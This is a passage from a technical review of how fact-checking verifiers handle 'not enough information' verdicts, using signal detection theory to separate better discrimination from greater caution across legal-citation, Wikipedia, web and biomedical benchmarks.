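Other models may behave differently. In another part of the study, ten models judged the same evidence, and this version of Qwen was the least likely to answer NEI to claims that annotators had settled. It is also a small model, and Pavlíček and colleagues did not repeat the full Wikipedia search with a larger one.

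### Evidence from the web and from medical abstracts

Results for real-world claims are based on much less data. Pavlíček and colleagues also used 100 claims from AVeriTeC, but only seven had the NEI label. The system got one of the seven right when it had a full collection of web pages to search.

Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025) describe a larger comparison in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*. All seven submissions were limited to open models that could run on a single graphics processor and return a verdict within a minute. The best scored 33.17% on a measure that requires both the right verdict and adequate evidence. According to Pavlíček and colleagues, no system scored above 0.1 on either the NEI claims or those with conflicting evidence.

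A system could get such a low score without mistaking related text for support. Its search may have found poor evidence, or it may have chosen REFUTE, by far the most common label in AVeriTeC. NEI claims are rare there, so a system that never predicted NEI would lose little in the overall score. The contest's hardware limits also excluded the strongest models of the time.

Medical claims raise the opposite problem to FEVER's. A claim may be labelled SUPPORT or REFUTE even though the retrieved text doesn't contain enough information to decide it, which makes NEI (not enough information) the right verdict on that text. Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, compared language models' verdicts on 1,752 biomedical and health claims. When the models only had to choose a label, their macro F1 averaged 0.331 without evidence, 0.343 with abstracts retrieved from the medical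 database PubMed, and 0.648 with the reference evidence.

The models' apparent failure to gain much from related abstracts may partly reflect how the abstracts were retrieved and the answers scored. When the original source was a known PubMed abstract, the search placed it in the top ten only 22% of the time. Many of the other abstracts may not have addressed the claim, and a verifier that correctly judged this should have answered "unaddressed", this dataset's version of NEI. But the labels describe the reference evidence, so that answer would be scored as a mistake whenever the reference evidence settled the claim.

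## Telling better discrimination from greater caution

A verifier can recognise every near miss by answering NEI to everything, so a high score on near misses means little unless we also know how often it rejects evidence that settles the claim. GPT-4o came close to rejecting everything in one of Verma's smaller experiments. It rejected all 34 citations in which the correct case was replaced by one that a court had distinguished, but also 20 of 27 valid citations of a similar kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro would rank lower on near misses alone, because it rejected 31 of the 34, but it rejected none of the valid citations.

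### Discrimination and threshold

How often a verifier answers NEI depends on its discrimination, which is how well it separates sufficient from insufficient evidence, and its threshold, which is the level of doubt at which it answers NEI. A stricter threshold catches more near misses, but it also rejects more sufficient evidence.

Signal detection theory can distinguish better discrimination from greater caution. *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* explains its usual model, in which internal signal strength follows two overlapping bell curves, one for cases with a signal and one for cases without. The decision-maker reports a signal whenever the strength exceeds a fixed criterion. For a verifier, the signal is insufficiency, and its strength is how insufficient the verifier rates the evidence. A hit is an NEI verdict on insufficient evidence, and a false alarm is an NEI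 verdict on sufficient evidence.

The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* (2025), a study of human perception, gives the formula:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The normal score z(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

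A verifier with 50% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of about 1, and so does one with 84% hits and 50% false alarms. The two discriminate equally well, but the second is more cautious. Guessing produces equal hit and false-alarm rates, and so a d′ of 0. If a verifier always answers NEI, both rates are 1 and their z-scores are infinite, so d′ is undefined. A common correction adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the total for each set, which gives a d′ of 0 if the two sets are the same size.

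### Wrong pages and valid citations

Verma reports both rates for each model but not d′, which can be calculated from them. The table shows the calculation for the models that rejected the most and the fewest wrong pages in court opinions.

| Model | Wrong pages rejected (hits) | Valid citations rejected (false alarms) | Normal scores | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 0.27 − (−0.39) | 0.66 |
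| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | −0.35 − (−1.74) | 1.39 |

Opus has about twice GPT-4o's d′, despite its low hit rate. If the bell curves are a fair description, a stricter Opus that rejected 34.9% of valid citations would catch about 84% of the wrong pages, and a more lenient GPT-4o that rejected 4.1% would catch about 14%.

Suppose a law firm checks 1,000 citations, of which 50 have the wrong page. GPT-4o would flag 30 of those 50 along with 332 valid citations, so a lawyer would find an error in about one of every 12 flagged citations. Opus would flag 18 of the 50 along with 39 valid citations, or about one error in every three flagged, but it would miss 32 errors where GPT-4o would miss 20. Which model is preferable depends on how bad a missed error is compared with a needless check.

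The calculation assumes that both curves are normal and equally wide, which a single pair of rates can't test. Subtracting the false alarm rate from the hit rate doesn't require this assumption, and it also puts Opus (32.4 points) ahead of GPT-4o (25.7). But it puts Gemini 3.1 Pro well ahead of Opus, at 45.3 points, although both have a d′ of 1.39. An extreme threshold lowers the simple difference for any verifier, while d′ depends heavily on the shape of the curve's tail when a rate is as low as 4.1%. We can therefore be fairly confident that Opus discriminates better than GPT-4o, but not that it ties with Gemini.

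Another problem is that the two rates come from different kinds of citation. Every wrong-page example gives a page, and the model received only that page. The false alarm rate covers all the valid citations, including those that give no page. For those, the model received the whole opinion. About 64% of the case citations in the opinions gave no page. A long opinion could make the supporting passage harder to find, or give the model more reasons to accept the citation, so including these citations could raise or lower d′. Comparisons between models are safer because they all judged the same mixture, but a matched test would use only valid citations that give a page.

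### Asking models to check the page

After reading GPT-5's mistakes, Verma wrote a second prompt, the page-grounded prompt, with instructions for the models to check that any quoted words appeared in the text and that this page, rather than the case in general, supported the specific statement. The models were also not to claim that a page "expressly states" something unless they could find those words or a close paraphrase. Verma also added an example of a wrong page from the right case.

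On opinions, all 14 configurations rejected more wrong pages with this prompt, by 10 to 28 percentage points, but also more valid citations, by 1 to 25 points. The d′ values suggest that most models became both more skeptical and more selective, although Verma concludes that the prompt made them "more skeptical overall, not more selective".

| Model | Wrong pages rejected | Valid citations rejected | d′ |
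|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.4% → 66.2% | 11.2% → 22.7% | 0.92 → 1.17 |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% → 77.5% | 34.9% → 49.3% | 0.66 → 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.9% → 57.6% | 12.8% → 18.8% | 1.08 → 1.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% → 51.5% | 4.1% → 5.1% | 1.39 → 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% → 77.9% | 11.9% → 36.4% | 1.41 → 1.12 |

By this measure, discrimination improved in 12 of the 14 configurations, stayed the same for Claude Sonnet 4 and got worse for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If GPT-4.1 had only become stricter, it would have rejected about 57% of wrong pages at its new false alarm rate. It rejected 66%, so a stricter threshold accounts for about 18 of the 28 points it gained, and better discrimination for the rest. For Opus, a stricter threshold accounts for only about 4 of 15 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 78% of wrong pages, less than the 86% it would have rejected if it had only become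 stricter.

Some of the smaller improvements could be due to chance. If about 70% of the 1,074 citations that gave a page were suitable for the test, as in the whole collection, there were roughly 750 wrong-page examples. The 95% margin around each d′ would then be a little over 0.1, and GPT-5's increase from 1.33 to 1.45 is only slightly larger.

The gains might also be smaller on new citations. The prompt's added example is one of GPT-5's errors from the same test, so Verma was partly testing the prompt on material used to write it. But the prompt did more than make the models search for quotations. GPT-5's rejection rate for wrong pages rose by 14.1 percentage points when the passage contained a quotation and by 10.5 points when it didn't.

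### Abstaining when the evidence may be enough

Language models can also be too cautious without a special prompt, as Rao and Callison-Burch's small verifier was on SciFact. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models the same evidence for 293 claims from FEVER, FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC. Annotators had labelled 215 of the claims SUPPORT or REFUTE, and each model returned NEI for between 17 and 82 of these.

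Larger models were not consistently less cautious. The smallest Qwen model, with 9 billion parameters, had the lowest count, 17, while the versions with 27 and 122 billion had 37 and 28. But a low count may only reflect a low threshold for treating evidence as sufficient. When the 9-billion-parameter model searched all of Wikipedia, it was right on 14 of 65 NEI (not enough information) claims.

These NEI verdicts can't all be counted as errors, because nobody checked whether each model had received sufficient evidence. Most of the evidence was probably sufficient by the annotators' standard, since the passages came from small stores of annotated evidence and a very similar search in the main experiment returned complete evidence for 226 of 228 claims. On 26 claims, at least seven of the ten models ended with NEI, which could mean that the annotators' standard differed from the models' or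 that the models shared a weakness.

One claim in the main experiment, that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a horror film, tests that standard. The evidence describes the film as science fiction. FEVER's label is REFUTE, but the small Qwen model answered NEI. A film can be both, as *Alien* is, so the evidence and the claim could both be true. Under FEVER's own guideline, calling someone an actor can't refute the claim that they were a lawyer. An encyclopaedia would normally mention that a film was horror, so the omission makes the claim less likely, but under the guideline's Shakira example, a refutation requires more than this. NEI therefore seems the better answer here.

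In other cases, the annotators' labels seem more defensible. Qwen treated "started living" as ambiguous when the evidence gave a date of birth, and it did not divide two stated numbers to check a percentage. It was also reluctant to reject four claims from satirical or fabricated news, because the passages described the claims' origins but not the events themselves. Professional fact-checkers often refute claims by tracing their origin, so whether Qwen was too cautious with these four depends on the rules the verifier is supposed to follow.

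Qwen answered NEI to 15 claims that the annotators had labelled SUPPORT or REFUTE, even though it had the complete annotated evidence for each. Pavlíček and colleagues sorted these claims by type with Claude's help and no independent check, so the types are only a rough guide. A d′ calculation would count all 15 as false alarms, including the one about the film, so some of what looks like poor discrimination may be disagreement about the standard of proof.

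### Correct verdicts turned into NEI

Caution can also come from outside the model. In the system that Pavlíček and colleagues tested, four validation rules check the model's reply, and a SUPPORT or REFUTE verdict that breaks a rule becomes NEI. The table shows how these rules affected Qwen's verdicts for the 293 claims with the small stores.

| Rule | What it requires | Verdicts changed | Correct before | Correct after |
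|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | At least one passage that Qwen marked as pointing the same way as its verdict | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Coverage | For SUPPORT, a statement that the evidence covers the whole claim | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict | A verdict of conflicting evidence if and only if passages point both ways | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Attribution | For claims with words such as "said" or "declared", evidence of who said it and when | 10 | 7 | 1 |

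The other nine changed verdicts were wrong both before and after. With the rules, correct verdicts fell from 71 to 65 on AVeriTeC and rose from 149 to 150 on the two Wikipedia datasets combined.

The attribution rule did the most damage because it matched particular words. One claim said that the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County "had been declared" by 11 March 2020. Qwen correctly refuted it with a passage stating that there were no confirmed cases on that date, but "declared" triggered a second check, which rejected the verdict. The rule also applied to a claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states", because the program parsed "states" as a verb.

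The stance rule sometimes discarded useful information. One FEVER claim is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. Qwen's reasoning and passage marking both treated the evidence as refuting the claim, but its verdict was SUPPORT. The rule detected the contradiction but could only replace SUPPORT with NEI. Across the ten models, 27 changed verdicts contained a contradiction like this, and in 19 the passage markings matched the correct label. A rule that used the markings to choose a new verdict would have been right more often.

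The ten-model comparison did not include the attribution rule, but the other three rules changed 57 correct verdicts to NEI and corrected only 22 wrong ones. Because such rules can only add NEI verdicts, they can raise near-miss recall even if they are poor at choosing which verdicts to change. Pavlíček and colleagues could count these changes only because they had kept each verdict from before applying the rules.

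### Scoring the evidence as a set

A verifier that scores passages separately also needs a rule for combining the scores. If it uses the highest support score, it may accept a claim because one passage looks convincing, even though another necessary fact is missing. If it averages the scores, several neutral passages can outweigh one that refutes the claim.

In SURE-RAG, Qiu and colleagues replaced these simple rules with a small trained classifier. DeBERTa first estimates the probability that each passage supports, refutes or is neutral towards a proposed answer. The classifier then receives a summary of the whole set, including the strongest support and refutation, the average neutrality, how much the passages disagree and, optionally, how uncertain the search was. It chooses SUPPORT, REFUTE or NEI for the set. The system gives the answer only if the label is SUPPORT and

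P(SUPPORT) − β*u* ≥ τ

Here *u* measures uncertainty, β determines how much uncertainty counts against an answer, and τ is the threshold. A developer can raise τ to make the system more cautious without retraining it. The next table shows the macro F1 on their HotpotQA test.

| Method | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.595 |
| Average score | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.728 |
| SURE-RAG without search uncertainty | 0.837 |
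| SURE-RAG with only highest and average scores | 0.838 |
| DeBERTa reading all the passages together | 0.889 |
| SURE-RAG | 0.895 |

SURE-RAG was also better than averaging at selecting a small share of questions to answer. When each method answered only the 30% of questions it scored highest, 16.4% of SURE-RAG's answers lacked support, compared with 25.9% for averaging. When each answered 70%, SURE-RAG no longer had an advantage.

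Much of the benefit of scoring the set may come from the search information. Removing the measures of disagreement, conflict or claim coverage one at a time made almost no difference, and removing the disagreement measure raised the score slightly, to 0.906. Removing search uncertainty lowered it to 0.837, no better than the version with only pooled scores. Those search scores came from the way Qiu and colleagues had built the dataset, and replacing them with BM25 scores gave 0.835. They argue that search information doesn't drive the result, since 0.837 is still far above 0.652. That gap supports using a trained classifier to combine the scores, but provides little support for adding the measures of disagreement and conflict.

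SURE-RAG also can't connect facts across passages, because DeBERTa reads each passage alone. It did well on a threshold-independent test that kept the question and answer the same but changed the evidence. In every pair, the probability of SUPPORT was higher with complete evidence than with insufficient evidence. This probability fell by an average of 0.42 when a necessary fact was missing and 0.77 when the evidence was related but insufficient in some other way, so an incomplete set was harder to recognise.

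### What to report

Testing each claim with both sufficient and insufficient evidence makes it harder for a verifier to do well through caution alone. If a pair counts only when both verdicts are right, a verifier that always answers NEI scores zero. The pairs also show whether the evidence changes the verifier's confidence. After BM25 training, DeBERTa recognised 69% of the checked near misses in NEI-CAP. But when Qiu and colleagues replaced a claim's sufficient evidence with an insufficient sentence from the same document, the probability of the original label fell in only 53.5% of pairs, little better than chance. Ideally the two pieces of evidence would also be alike in length and style, but they did not match them for either.

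Qiu and colleagues recommend that any evaluation with an NEI label report six things:

1. How the insufficient evidence was made.
2. Surface features such as length and overlap, for each label and construction.
3. Which examples people have checked, with intervals for small sets.
4. The overall score, the score for each construction and the worst of these.
5. The false support and false refute rates.
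6. The model and how it was trained.

The list omits the false alarm rate, so a verifier that always answered NEI would score perfectly on the fifth item. The overall score would show that there was a problem, but not whether the cause was too much caution or confusion between SUPPORT and REFUTE. For Qwen2.5, the published scores imply that fine-tuning on the balanced mixture reduced false alarms from about 19% to 5%. A reader who looked only at its lower recall on the checked near misses would miss this improvement.

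Confidence intervals matter most for small sets and extreme results. Placeholder-trained DeBERTa recognised none of the checked near misses. The usual bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the results, gives an interval from 0 to 0 because every resample also contains no successes. Qiu and colleagues therefore added an exact interval, which runs from 0 to 6.6%.

Measuring discrimination takes even more data, because the hit rate and the false alarm rate are both uncertain. With 54 insufficient and 54 sufficient examples, a verifier with a hit rate of 69% and a false alarm rate of 20% would have a d′ of 1.34, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.5. About 1,000 examples of each kind would reduce the margin to 0.12.
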